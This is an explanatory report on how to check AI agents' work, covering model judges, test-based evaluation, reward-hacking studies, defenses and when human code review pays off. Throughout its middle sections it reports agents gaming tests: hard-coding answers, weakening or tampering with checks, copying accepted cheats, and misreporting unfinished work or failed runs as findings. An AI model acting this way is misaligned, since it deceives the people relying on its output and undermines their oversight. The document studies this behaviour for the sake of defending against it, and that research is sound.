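Experts can also grade work for which no tests exist. The research group Epoch AI compared models' work with the standards it applies to its employees. In the first round, in October, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help.

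Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric's criteria on average. They stress that a 65% score is a failure, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back if an employee had submitted it. The score also doesn't mean that 65% of the labor is done, since the models may have met the easier criteria.

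In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a trial experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A program could have counted the empty answers, but recognizing that they made the finding worthless required understanding the experiment's purpose.

The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that involved judgment. Hong and colleagues had already removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try.

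In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the staff standard on any task. The six included the top two models on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a high rank there doesn't guarantee work that an expert would accept. All the tasks came from one organization, so other employers might get different results.

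### Repeatable and valid verdicts

A team can make a model judge more consistent by fixing its version and prompt and turning off random word choice. Small differences can remain when a company hosts the model, because the exact arithmetic may depend on what other requests the server is handling. The team can avoid these differences by running a model on its own machines under fixed conditions, or by saving and reusing the verdict for each patch. The judge then fits the definition of a deterministic checker.

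But that definition is easy to meet. A program could convert each patch into a number and accept the patch if the number is even. It would always return the same result for the same patch, but it would accept about half of the bad patches.

*The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) explains the distinction teachers and examiners make between reliability and validity. A test is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Different markers would give the same score on a ten-word spelling test, but that score would be a poor measure of how well a student writes.

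Similarly, Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Opus's high-effort reviews, and none of the verdicts changed. With so few repeats, the true rate of changed verdicts could still be as high as about 16%. Even if Opus's verdicts never changed, it would still accept the 25 wrong patches it accepted at that setting.

Inconsistent verdicts set a minimum on the error rate. Suppose every patch is either acceptable or not, and two verdicts on the same patch differ in a fraction *d* of cases. Whenever they differ, exactly one is wrong, so their average error rate is at least *d*/2. For example, the two language models that checked OpenBioRQ's citations rejected 15.9% and 10.6% of the cited papers. They must have disagreed on at least 5.3% of the papers, so their average error rate was at least 2.65%, even if each was consistent with itself. If two judges never disagree, the minimum is zero, but they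 could still both be wrong in any fraction of cases.

Repeatable verdicts let a developer reproduce a rejection while looking for its cause, and last month's measurements of the judge's error rates still apply if the patches are similar. But a fixed judge can still give different verdicts on two patches that differ only in a variable name, because they are different inputs. The author of a linter rule can work out which edits will change its result, but nobody can do this reliably for a language model. A team can at least test the judge on pairs of equivalent patches. The team has to measure the error rates again whenever it changes models, which it may have to do when a company retires an old version.

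To test whether a judge is valid, a team needs cases with trustworthy answers, including plenty of bad patches. DoorDash built such a set by comparing its engineers' labels with the original findings and a model judge's verdicts. Where these disagreed, people examined the evidence and decided the answer. This corrects many errors, but it misses cases where all three sources are wrong in the same way, because people review only the disagreements.

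Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 of their labels, because rechecking only the ones a reviewer disputed could have made the reviewer look better but not worse. Language models applied a set of written rules, and the researchers checked the results. Eight patches had their labels changed from wrong to correct, and three from correct to wrong. Those three had passed both sets of tests, but each mishandled an input that neither set included. A developer could now add those inputs to the tests.

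## How agents exploit or neglect what the checks leave out

Once a test is added, the next agent can often read it or run it while working. The agent can respond in three ways that make its work look better than it is.

An agent can neglect a property that no check measures. The customer export might pass every test even though its code bypasses the shared function that keeps each business's data separate. An agent can also fit its output to a check it knows about, for example by writing code that returns 90 whenever it receives the exact orders and refund in the developer's test. Or it can interfere with the check itself, such as by weakening a test. Suppressing a correct linter warning and replacing a specification with a vacuous one are mild forms of interference.

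A pass means something different in each case. If the agent neglected what the checks leave out, the work has the properties they measure but lacks others. If the agent fitted its program to the tests, the program works on the tested inputs but perhaps on no others. If the agent interfered with the checks, the pass provides no evidence about the work.

These descriptions concern what an agent did, regardless of its intent. Researchers call it "reward hacking" when an agent scores well on a measure without doing what the measure stands for, but they disagree about which of the three behaviors count.

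### Ten units of effort

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) offers an economic explanation for neglect when workers have several tasks, some easier to measure than others. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills in the exams and less on curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

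Suppose a worker divides ten units of effort between a measured part, *m*, and an unmeasured part, *u*, and the value of the result is *m* × *u*. This value, *m*(10 − *m*), is highest when the worker splits the effort evenly, which gives 5 × 5 = 25. If the worker's pay depends on *m* alone, the worker puts all ten units into *m*, and the value is 10 × 0 = 0.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a similar result for a homeowner and a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes, and the job is worthless without care. They assume that the builder is willing to work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and to divide them as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, gives the builder a reason to put all the effort into speed, so the best contract has no bonus.

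The result depends on how *m* and *u* combine. If the value were *m* + *u*, rewarding *m* alone would do no harm, because every split gives 10. Rewarding *m* can even increase *u* if work on one makes the other easier. For example, an agent that has to study the existing code to pass the tests might become more likely to reuse it.

Training a model on test results resembles paying for *m*. Companies let a model attempt many programming tasks and adjust it to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to this case. They assume only that an AI agent behaves as if it maximized a weighted combination of the qualities of its work, not that it wants anything. The evaluation adds weight to the qualities it measures, and the others have only whatever weight the agent gives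 to its user's real goals.

Wang and Huang prove that such an agent always divides its effort less well than the user would like, provided the evaluation has some influence and misses some qualities. The loss can be small or large. In the earlier example, an agent that gave *m* twice the weight of *u* would maximize *m*² × *u*, spending about 6.7 units on *m* and 3.3 on *u*, for a value of 22. With ten times the weight, the split would be 9.1 to 0.9 and the value about 8. The proof doesn't show which case is closer to how real agents behave.

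The analogy with a paid worker is also imperfect. A teacher expects a bonus for this year's scores, but a released model gets nothing for passing its user's tests. Its weights stay fixed while it works, so any tendency to favor the tests must come from habits it acquired in training or from what it reads during the task. An agent's effort also isn't fixed at ten units, since it can usually keep working as long as someone pays. And a builder on a fixed wage still knows what the homeowner wants, whereas an agent that loses access to the tests also loses information about what is broken.

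### A demo in place of a library

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) at Microsoft gave agents the same job with and without access to tests. They used GitHub Copilot's command-line agent with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The job was to take an interactive data table written for React, a framework for building web pages, and reproduce it for another framework, Angular. The instructions explicitly asked for a library of parts that other developers could use in their own applications, and ruled out a single large demo.

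The researchers had 222 tests that operated the table in a browser. A library displays nothing by itself, so the tests ran on a demo, a small application that was supposed to show the library's parts in use. Each agent made three attempts under each of three conditions, which gave 18 runs:

- In the condition without tests, the agent decided for itself how to check its work, and the researchers ran the 222 tests afterward.
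- In the condition with tests and a warning, the agent could run the tests whenever it liked. It saw each test's name and result but not its code. The instructions called the tests "a development aid, not as the goal".
- In the condition with tests and no warning, the researchers removed that phrase and some of the advice on how to work.

They then audited four parts of the table that keep track of state: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. For each part, they checked whether the library contained it and whether the demo used the library's version. The last column of the table below counts the parts that failed.

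| Agent | Condition | Tests passed in each run, out of 222 | Parts missing from the library or unused by the demo, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No tests | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tests and warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tests, no warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | No tests | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Tests and warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
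| GPT-5.5 | Tests, no warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the tests, the agents wrote real libraries that lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviors. They checked their work with small tests of their own, which didn't cover clicking and dragging. One Claude run considered a browser test but decided against it.

Agents used the 222 tests in 11 runs, all of which scored 221 or 222. But in seven of the 11, the demo did some of the library's work itself. Twelve parts existed in the library but the demo never called them, and eight were missing from the library. One GPT-5.5 run produced no library, only a single-file demo of 1,758 lines, although the agent's closing message listed sorting, selection and resizing among the finished parts. The agent in the run that scored 161 never used the tests and delivered a library after about nine minutes.

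Ma and colleagues confirmed the audit by ablation, disabling components to see what depended on them. They tested one Claude run and one GPT-5.5 run that had both passed all 222 tests, including 29 for resizing. When they replaced the resizing code in Claude's library with code that did nothing, 12 of the 29 tests failed. All 29 still passed after the same change to GPT-5.5's library, because the demo had its own copy of the resizing code. Disabling the other 11 unused parts had no effect either. The test scores therefore did not distinguish a library that worked from one that nothing used.

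Claude did better than GPT-5.5, with demos that relied fully on the library in four of its six runs with the 222 tests. GPT-5.5's demos did so in none of the five runs in which it ran the tests. But Claude's four runs included neither the file that other developers need to install the library nor any tests written by Claude. All three Claude runs without the 222 tests had included both. Claude also chose different project tools in most of the later runs, which may explain part of the change.

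Claude left parts unused in two of three runs without the warning and in none of three runs with it. The warning may have helped, but with so few runs, a split that uneven would occur by chance 40% of the time.

Ma and colleagues call this behavior "building to the test" rather than reward hacking, a term they reserve for exploiting a flawed or leaky measure. Their tests were fair, since the original React table passed all 222. The agents couldn't read the tests' code, and no instruction made passing them the goal. In the terms used here, the behavior is mainly neglect, because the agents' code genuinely did what the tests checked but was harder to reuse, which the tests didn't measure.

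Lack of effort doesn't explain the agents' shortfall. Claude's runs lasted 65 to 221 minutes with the tests and roughly 17 to 27 minutes without them. In the 12 cases of unused library code, the agents had written the same behavior twice. Some of the agents' notes suggest they treated the tests as the definition of the job. One GPT-5.5 run planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". Ma and colleagues leave open whether the agents knew they were falling short.

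The experiment covered only one task and one command-line tool. Agents with access to the tests also received official examples, so the tests weren't the only difference. The runs without tests delivered no demo that the tests could use, so the researchers wrote a demo to call each library. The zeros in those rows therefore show that the libraries had the required parts, but not that the agents would have used them in their own demos.

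### Features that work only one at a time

A team can look for fitting to the visible tests by comparing results on those tests with results on held-out ones. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) did this in *SpecBench* for 30 programs that agents had to build. The programs ranged in size from a parser for a common data format, with about 1,500 lines in the reference version, to an operating system kernel with about 110,000.

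Each visible test covered one feature, and the held-out tests combined features. For a database, visible tests might check separately that the program can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test would ask for all three in one query. The written specification required the combinations too, so a correct program would pass both sets. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking as:

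> gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

In the most blatant case, OpenAI's Codex wrote a "compiler" that recognized the visible test programs and looked up their output in a 2,900-line table instead of translating the C code. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software managing the run selected the lookup-table version because it ranked versions by their score on the visible tests.

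Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature without connecting the pieces. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests, because the code that grouped rows couldn't find columns from a joined table.

The worst gaps were much larger for bigger programs. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the 90th percentile of the gap, which one run in ten exceeds, rises by about 27 percentage points (28 in their abstract) for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. But size is a weak predictor for any particular task. The trend has an R² of 0.21, where 1 is a perfect fit.

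### Inability or gaming

A gap doesn't prove that an agent gamed the tests, because an agent that can't design a database whose features work together will get the same scores as one that never tries. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out that the gap is a difference between test outcomes, whereas stored answers or altered tests in the code are direct evidence of gaming.

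Zhao and colleagues' own results support this objection. All their models did almost equally well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did worse on the held-out tests, so the gap between their two scores was larger. They describe this as more reward hacking by weaker models, but lower ability alone could produce the larger gap.

The gap is also a poor measure of quality. A program that fails every test has the ideal gap of zero, as did some compilers that didn't work. Claude's C compiler, which Zhao and colleagues tested separately, passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Its gap was 14.5 points, compared with 10 for the compiler that lost to the table, but it passed nearly twice the share of held-out tests.

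Claude's compiler lost most of those points by accepting invalid programs, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. Its development was guided by GCC's torture test suite, which checks only that valid programs run correctly. This is another case of neglect and has little to do with ability, since counting a function's arguments is far easier than much of what the compiler already did.

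Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set to learn how much of the gap came from missing feedback. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so agents could apparently do the work once the visible tests covered it. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely moved, which suggests those combinations were hard to build. The gap therefore reflects both neglect and inability, in proportions that vary by task.

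*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses a different design that removes inability from the measurement. It altered tests so that they contradicted the written description of the task. In one problem, the correct count for one input is 2, but the altered test expects 3. The agents were told to follow the description, so any agent whose program passes has disobeyed. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of altered SWE-bench tasks, but only 2.9% of a matching set of short contest problems. On the SWE-bench tasks, more capable models generally cheated more, the opposite of the trend Zhao and colleagues found. The models are from 2025 and the rates are out of date, but the opposite trends are a good reason not to treat the two measurements as equivalent.

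The agents' own notes are another source of evidence. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined 681 runs that two model judges had labeled as reward hacking. In 404 of them (59%), the agent had identified the shortcut in its notes or questioned there whether its method was valid. In 291 of those runs, it presented the shortcut as a successful strategy.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

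Agents increasingly work in teams that can read one another's code. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test how this affects cheating. Each task was a contest problem from Zhong and colleagues' benchmark, with one wrong answer in its visible tests. The instructions forbade changing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or stop and report the fault.

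Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in what the teams were told, saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it. Like the agents that built demos, these agents seem to have taken the description of the check to mean that passing it was their job.

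Seeing another agent get away with cheating had an even stronger effect. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered cheating from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw these cheats still cheated.

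Vaid suggests that agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, which would explain why changing the label changed their behavior. The record also shows agents a method that passes the faulty test, which would explain why many of them copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected. If agents are learning cheats from the record in this way, a team should remove the rejected ones, but Vaid didn't test this.

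The effect partly carried over to new work. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the code of six neighbors. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents cheated more often if at least one neighbor had cheated (44%) than if none had (2%). This comparison is weaker causal evidence than the label experiments, because the way each network had developed partly determined which agents had cheating neighbors. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

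The timing of warnings mattered. After an honest agent posted a message about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one marked as accepted in the record.

Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. Because correct code always failed a test, Vaid's percentages describe what agents do when honest work can't pass, not how often they cheat in ordinary work. But agents do meet such tests in practice. OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro found many that reject correct solutions.

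### Matching the defense to the behavior

No single defense covers all three behaviors.

| Defense | Neglect | Fitting | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Helps only with the properties they test | Strong while the tests stay hidden | Helps if the agent can't reach them |
| Checks the agent can't edit | No effect | No effect | Strong against direct changes |
| Ablation | Strong against unused components | Can expose code that stored answers have replaced | No effect |
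| Opposed checks | Strong for the properties they measure | Strong only if they go beyond known inputs | No effect |

Held-out tests immediately exposed the table-based compiler. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, partly because an agent can hardly guess a deliberately wrong answer it has never seen. Hiding the tests also lowered scores on the original, fair tasks because the agents lost useful feedback. A team can keep some tests visible for feedback and hold others back for the final decision. Vaid similarly recommends that a shared system label work accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

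Even when their code is hidden, tests don't stay held out if an agent can run them and revise its work. The agents in Ma and colleagues' experiment never saw the code of the 222 tests, but Claude ran them between 35 and 114 times in each run and could edit its work after every result, so the rule of three no longer applies. Using held-out tests to choose between finished versions causes a similar problem. If the software managing the Codex run had used held-out tests to choose the genuine compiler, it would have needed new ones to measure that compiler fairly.

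All 222 tests ran on the demos, and the demos worked, so more tests of the same kind would not have revealed that the libraries were unused. A held-out test for reusability would have to build a different application from the library alone.

Agents can interfere with checks, so the checks need to be outside their control. *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a small coding agent, describes a grader that discards the agent's changes to the graded test files and restores its own versions. The agent can still try to weaken those tests, but doing so can't change its score. The paper records whether an attempt was "present" separately from whether it could have been "effective". Both records are useful, because an agent that makes a harmless attempt on a protected check may also tamper with an unprotected one. Regehr has seen agents omit inconvenient benchmarks and tamper with a coverage measurement,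 and advises watching them while they work as well as inspecting the results.

Protecting the tests doesn't stop an agent from fitting its code to them. Zhong and colleagues found that making the tests read-only helped most with models that had mainly cheated by editing them, such as Claude Opus 4.1. Other models could still write code tailored to particular tests. Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will put effort into work that is harder to evaluate, which file permissions would not prevent.

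Instructions can reduce cheating, but the effect varies by model. On one set of altered contest problems, the strictest of four prompts cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time. Letting agents stop and ask for a person cut GPT-5's rate on altered SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. In both runs where GPT-5.5 used Ma and colleagues' tests despite the warning, it left library parts unused. Asking an agent to criticize its own work is even less dependable. In an earlier study of code optimization that Zhao and colleagues include with their paper, one form of self-criticism reduced what they counted as reward hacking from 78.5% to 59.1% on one benchmark, but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on another.

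Ablation helps detect neglect because it tests whether a component does anything. It works like the mutation testing described earlier, but removes a whole component. An unchanged score can also mean that the tests are weak, however. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) cites a study of 19 open-source projects in which a median of 10.1% of the functions examined could lose all their code without any test failing. *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (2018) describes one such function, which reports an error if it receives too few inputs. The six tests that ran it always supplied enough, so they still passed when its code was removed, but a user who supplied too few would no longer see the error. Ma and colleagues avoided this confusion by also confirming in the source code that the demos never called the library parts in question.

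An agent has few easy ways to score well when two checks penalize opposite errors. Regehr's pair of checks, described earlier, tested Codex's compiler functions for soundness (whether the facts they derive are true) and precision (how much they can derive). For example, if the last binary digit of *x* is 0, a function can derive that the last digit of 2 × *x* + *x* is also 0. A function that reports every digit as unknown scores badly on precision, and one that reports every digit as known fails on soundness.

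In the example with ten units of effort, this means measuring *u* as well as *m*. Similarly, a compiler's tests can check both that it accepts valid programs and that it rejects invalid ones. A library's tests can check that the demo works with the library and fails without it.

Opposed checks prevent fitting only if the agent can't prepare for the exact inputs. Regehr's tool verifies soundness, so a table of answers to known cases wouldn't satisfy it. But if a team always checks the customer export's accuracy and speed on the same 50 customers, a program that stored those 50 totals would pass both checks.

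Agents can also neglect whatever the checks don't measure. Regehr set no limit on code size, and Codex wrote large functions, which a simple cap would have prevented. He knows of no good automated check for software architecture. His example is JustHTML, a program for reading web pages that an agent developed against a large existing test suite. The agent produced a poor architecture, and the developer had to manually guide it through reorganizing the code.

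For such properties, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest changing the jobs instead of the rewards, by giving the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker and the rest to another. A team could have one agent write the library without access to the browser tests, and another build the demo and run the tests. The second agent might still copy the library's work into the demo, so the team would also need a structural rule against that, or an ablation. None of these experiments divided the work this way.

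## Which work can run without supervision

Even after a team adds every check it has the resources for, some properties remain unchecked. So the team has to decide which changes a person should read before they become part of the product.

Suppose a change has passed all its checks. Let *p* be the chance that it still violates an unchecked property, *L* the loss if it does and the team merges it, *r* the share of such violations that a reviewer would catch, and *C* the cost of the review, including any delay. Without a review, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, the team pays *C* and still expects to lose *p*(1 − *r*)*L* to violations the reviewer misses. The review is worthwhile if it lowers the total, which happens when:

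> *p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

The table applies this rule to two changes, using invented numbers. In the first, a routine dependency update, an agent moves the project to a newer version of an outside library. The second lets customers stay logged in for a month. For the second change, the checks might not cover whether changing a password also logs out anyone who has broken into the account.

| Invented values | Dependency update | Login change |
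|---|---|---|
| Chance of a violation (*p*) | 1% | 3% |
| Share a reviewer would catch (*r*) | 30% | 50% |
| Loss from a violation (*L*) | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected saving from review (*p* × *r* × *L*) | $6 | $3,000 |
| Cost of review (*C*) | $50 | $200 |

The team should merge the update unread and review the login change. Nobody knows these risks precisely, but both decisions would stay the same even if the update's true risk were eight times its estimate or the login change's were a tenth of its estimate.

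A large expected loss doesn't by itself justify a review. Suppose one update in 10,000 contains malicious code that would cost the team $5 million. The expected loss is $500 per update, but if a reviewer would spot only 2% of such attacks, a review would reduce that loss by only $10. The team would probably gain more by waiting a week before installing new versions, so that other users can discover an attack first.

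### Damage that lasts or stays hidden

The loss depends on how soon someone notices the fault and how much of the damage the team can undo. If an update breaks the layout of a page, users may complain within the hour, and the team can restore the old version in minutes. If the customer export gives wrong totals that cost a business $100 a day, the loss is $100 if someone notices the next day and $9,000 if it takes 90 days for anyone to notice. If the export sends one business's customer list to another, the team can't get the file back even if it notices immediately.

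Delay in finding a fault also gives agents time to build on it, which is one reason to keep running the tests for earlier features, as Pan and colleagues advise.

Instead of having a change reviewed, a team can sometimes reduce the loss from faults by releasing the change to 1% of customers first or keeping the old version ready to restore. This works for faults that appear quickly, but it does little about code that is hard to modify, because the difficulty may not appear for months.

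### Small risks over many changes

Suppose each of 20 changes has an independent 10% chance of eroding an unchecked property, for instance by bypassing the shared function that reads customer records. The chance that at least one change erodes the property is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Even at 1% per change, it is about 18%.

For some properties, a single lapse can cause serious harm, such as a leak of customer data. A single lapse in code tidiness hardly matters, but the total cost can grow faster than the number of lapses, because each one makes the others harder to find and fix. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *k* lapses cost the team $20 × *k*², so one lapse costs $20 and ten cost $2,000. If each change has a 10% chance of a lapse, the first change adds an expected loss of only $2, so a $50 review looks like a waste. But 200 unreviewed changes would produce about 20 lapses, at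 an expected cost of about $8,400.

Reviewing all 200 changes would cost $10,000. The team could instead merge them unread and spend $500 on a thorough cleanup after every 50 changes. If each cleanup removes every lapse, the expected total is about $4,400, because only about five lapses build up before each cleanup.

### Mathematics that Lean can check

Review adds least when the checks cover nearly everything people want. Formalizing a known proof, which means rewriting it in a language like Lean, comes close to this. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, and mathematicians expected a formalization to take years. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents finished one in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*.

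People directed little of the work. Anthropic's timeline of the run, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, reports that people wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem, though they occasionally commented on priorities. But the agents built on years of human work in Mathlib and in a project at Imperial College London. The first attempts also failed because the agents lost track of the project's state, and people had to change the setup. The agents then shared a graph of theorem statements and used it to decide what to prove next.

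The agents usually checked one another's statements before trying to prove them. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. These reviews saved time, but the result's correctness didn't depend on them, because Lean would have rejected any proof of the false lemma.

The platform checked each proof separately and assumed that any theorems the proof used were true, so in principle two theorems could have passed by relying on each other. The project therefore rechecked all 29,511 theorems from source and looked for such circular dependencies. Another tool confirmed that the final statement matched Mathlib's.

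Lean doesn't check readability, and Anthropic notes that the code is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept. Kevin Buzzard, who leads the Imperial project, told Anthropic that such proofs are now robust enough to build on. But The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* also reports his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. A human review of 13 million lines would add almost nothing for someone who only wants to be sure that the theorem follows from the axioms.

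Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a larger project with more human direction, which formalized the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. The classification is a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Over 24 days, engineers and mathematicians at Axiom Math directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), lists 31 contributors and includes the blueprint they gave the agents at the start.

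The formal proof had to depart from the published record in 34 noteworthy places. The most substantial departure concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where a published argument had a problem and the project used a different one. Lean can confirm that the new argument is valid, but deciding whether the old one was wrong or just badly expressed may take someone who understands what its author meant. Axiom consulted several experts about the list of errors.

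People also have more to check in the statement of this theorem than in Fermat's, because it has to define 16 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, among others. If one definition were accidentally broad enough to include every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial. Xena recommends testing any AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and noted in November that nobody had yet systematically tested the code for many recent results.

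### A million lines of agent-written code

Ordinary software has no check as complete as Lean's, but some teams merge agents' work without reading it. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI product whose engineers write none of the code. In five months, Codex wrote about a million lines, including the tests and internal tools, and a team that began with three engineers merged about 1,500 pull requests. Hundreds of OpenAI employees have used the product, and some people outside the company are testing it.

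The team turned many of its design rules into linters. Each business area has six layers, from data types to the user interface, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. Shared services such as login must enter through a single interface. Other rules cover the structure of log entries, the names of data types and the size of files. The team writes repair instructions for the agent into the error messages.

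It leaves other choices open. For example, Codex must check the structure of data where it enters the program, but can decide how. When written guidance fails to prevent a problem, the team turns the guidance into a check.

Agents also do almost all the reviewing. Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until they all approve it. People may review a pull request but don't have to, and agents often merge their own. Few checks can block a merge, and the team often reruns a flaky test later instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo's reason is that agents produce changes far faster than people can read them, so "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Lopopolo says the same policy would be irresponsible in a project with low output.

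Some of the effort saved on review went into cleanup. Codex copies the patterns it finds in the code, so bad ones tend to spread. At first, the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, removing what they called "AI slop". They later wrote down principles, such as using shared utilities instead of writing new helper functions. Background agents now look for code that breaks these principles and propose fixes, most of which take a person less than a minute to review.

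Lopopolo gives no defect rates, and OpenAI sells Codex, so the account is better evidence that a team can work this way than that the resulting software is good. Faults in an internal trial also do less harm than faults in a bank's software. The team says it doesn't yet know whether the architecture will stay coherent over years or where human judgment adds the most.

### Turning failures into checks

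*Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of work without code review. One of the researchers, a software engineering professor, spent 12 weeks using Claude to build a system that makes course documents accessible to people with disabilities. The professor read almost none of the code but treated repeated failures as signs that the project lacked a rule.

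At first, for example, a group of agents audited the code to see whether its components stayed within their boundaries. As the project grew, the code no longer fit into an agent's context. The audits became expensive, their results varied, and the code's structure deteriorated. The professor then created a catalog that recorded each component's folders, type of boundary and relevant checks. Deterministic analyses based on the catalog gradually replaced the auditing agents.

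In another case, agents kept breaking rules that nobody had told them about. They corrected the errors when a check failed, but wasted time and tokens in the process. The professor built a tool that finds the rules for the files an agent is about to edit and adds them to the agent's instructions.

By the end, the project had 420,000 lines of product code and 1.16 million lines of supporting tests, analyses, documentation and tools, including 577 analyses written for the project. The professor's salary made up about $50,000 of the $60,000 cost, so a person was still doing a lot of work. Much of that work was deciding which failures were isolated mistakes and which called for a new rule.

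The method works only if someone notices the failures. The professor accepted work that showed no sign of failure. The team learned from users that some documents had passed the accessibility checkers but no longer meant the same as the originals. A flaw in login code might go unnoticed until an attacker exploited it.

The study covers one expert who could change any part of the project, and it has no comparison group. The professor reused the lessons in two smaller projects, which progressed faster at first but also had new kinds of failure. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) reports a similar case in which the developer was also the user and could judge the results with almost no effort. Even there, checks sometimes didn't help because nobody ran them or they tested the wrong behavior.

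### When reviewers run out of time

A company can also lose human review without deciding which changes are safe to merge without it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

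| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a human-written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

If the 89% also describes early 2025, the number of pull requests without human review has grown about ninefold (3.1 × 32% compared with 11%). People commented on more pull requests than before, but on a smaller share of the total.

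The share of changes that developers later reverted fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues consider this evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures don't capture defects, incidents or poor maintainability. The measures could therefore have missed a gradual decline in quality.

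The pressure on reviewers lowers *r* in the rule when it makes them hurry, and other studies suggest that this pressure is common. In a survey of 239 reviewers, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that 77.8% had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers reported that the size and number of these changes strained their attention and led to shallow or missed reviews.

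*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI received a human review throughout the period. The rate for developers who later operated fleets of agents was already lower in early 2024, at about 50%, before they had agents. It then dropped below 30% when they operated fleets.

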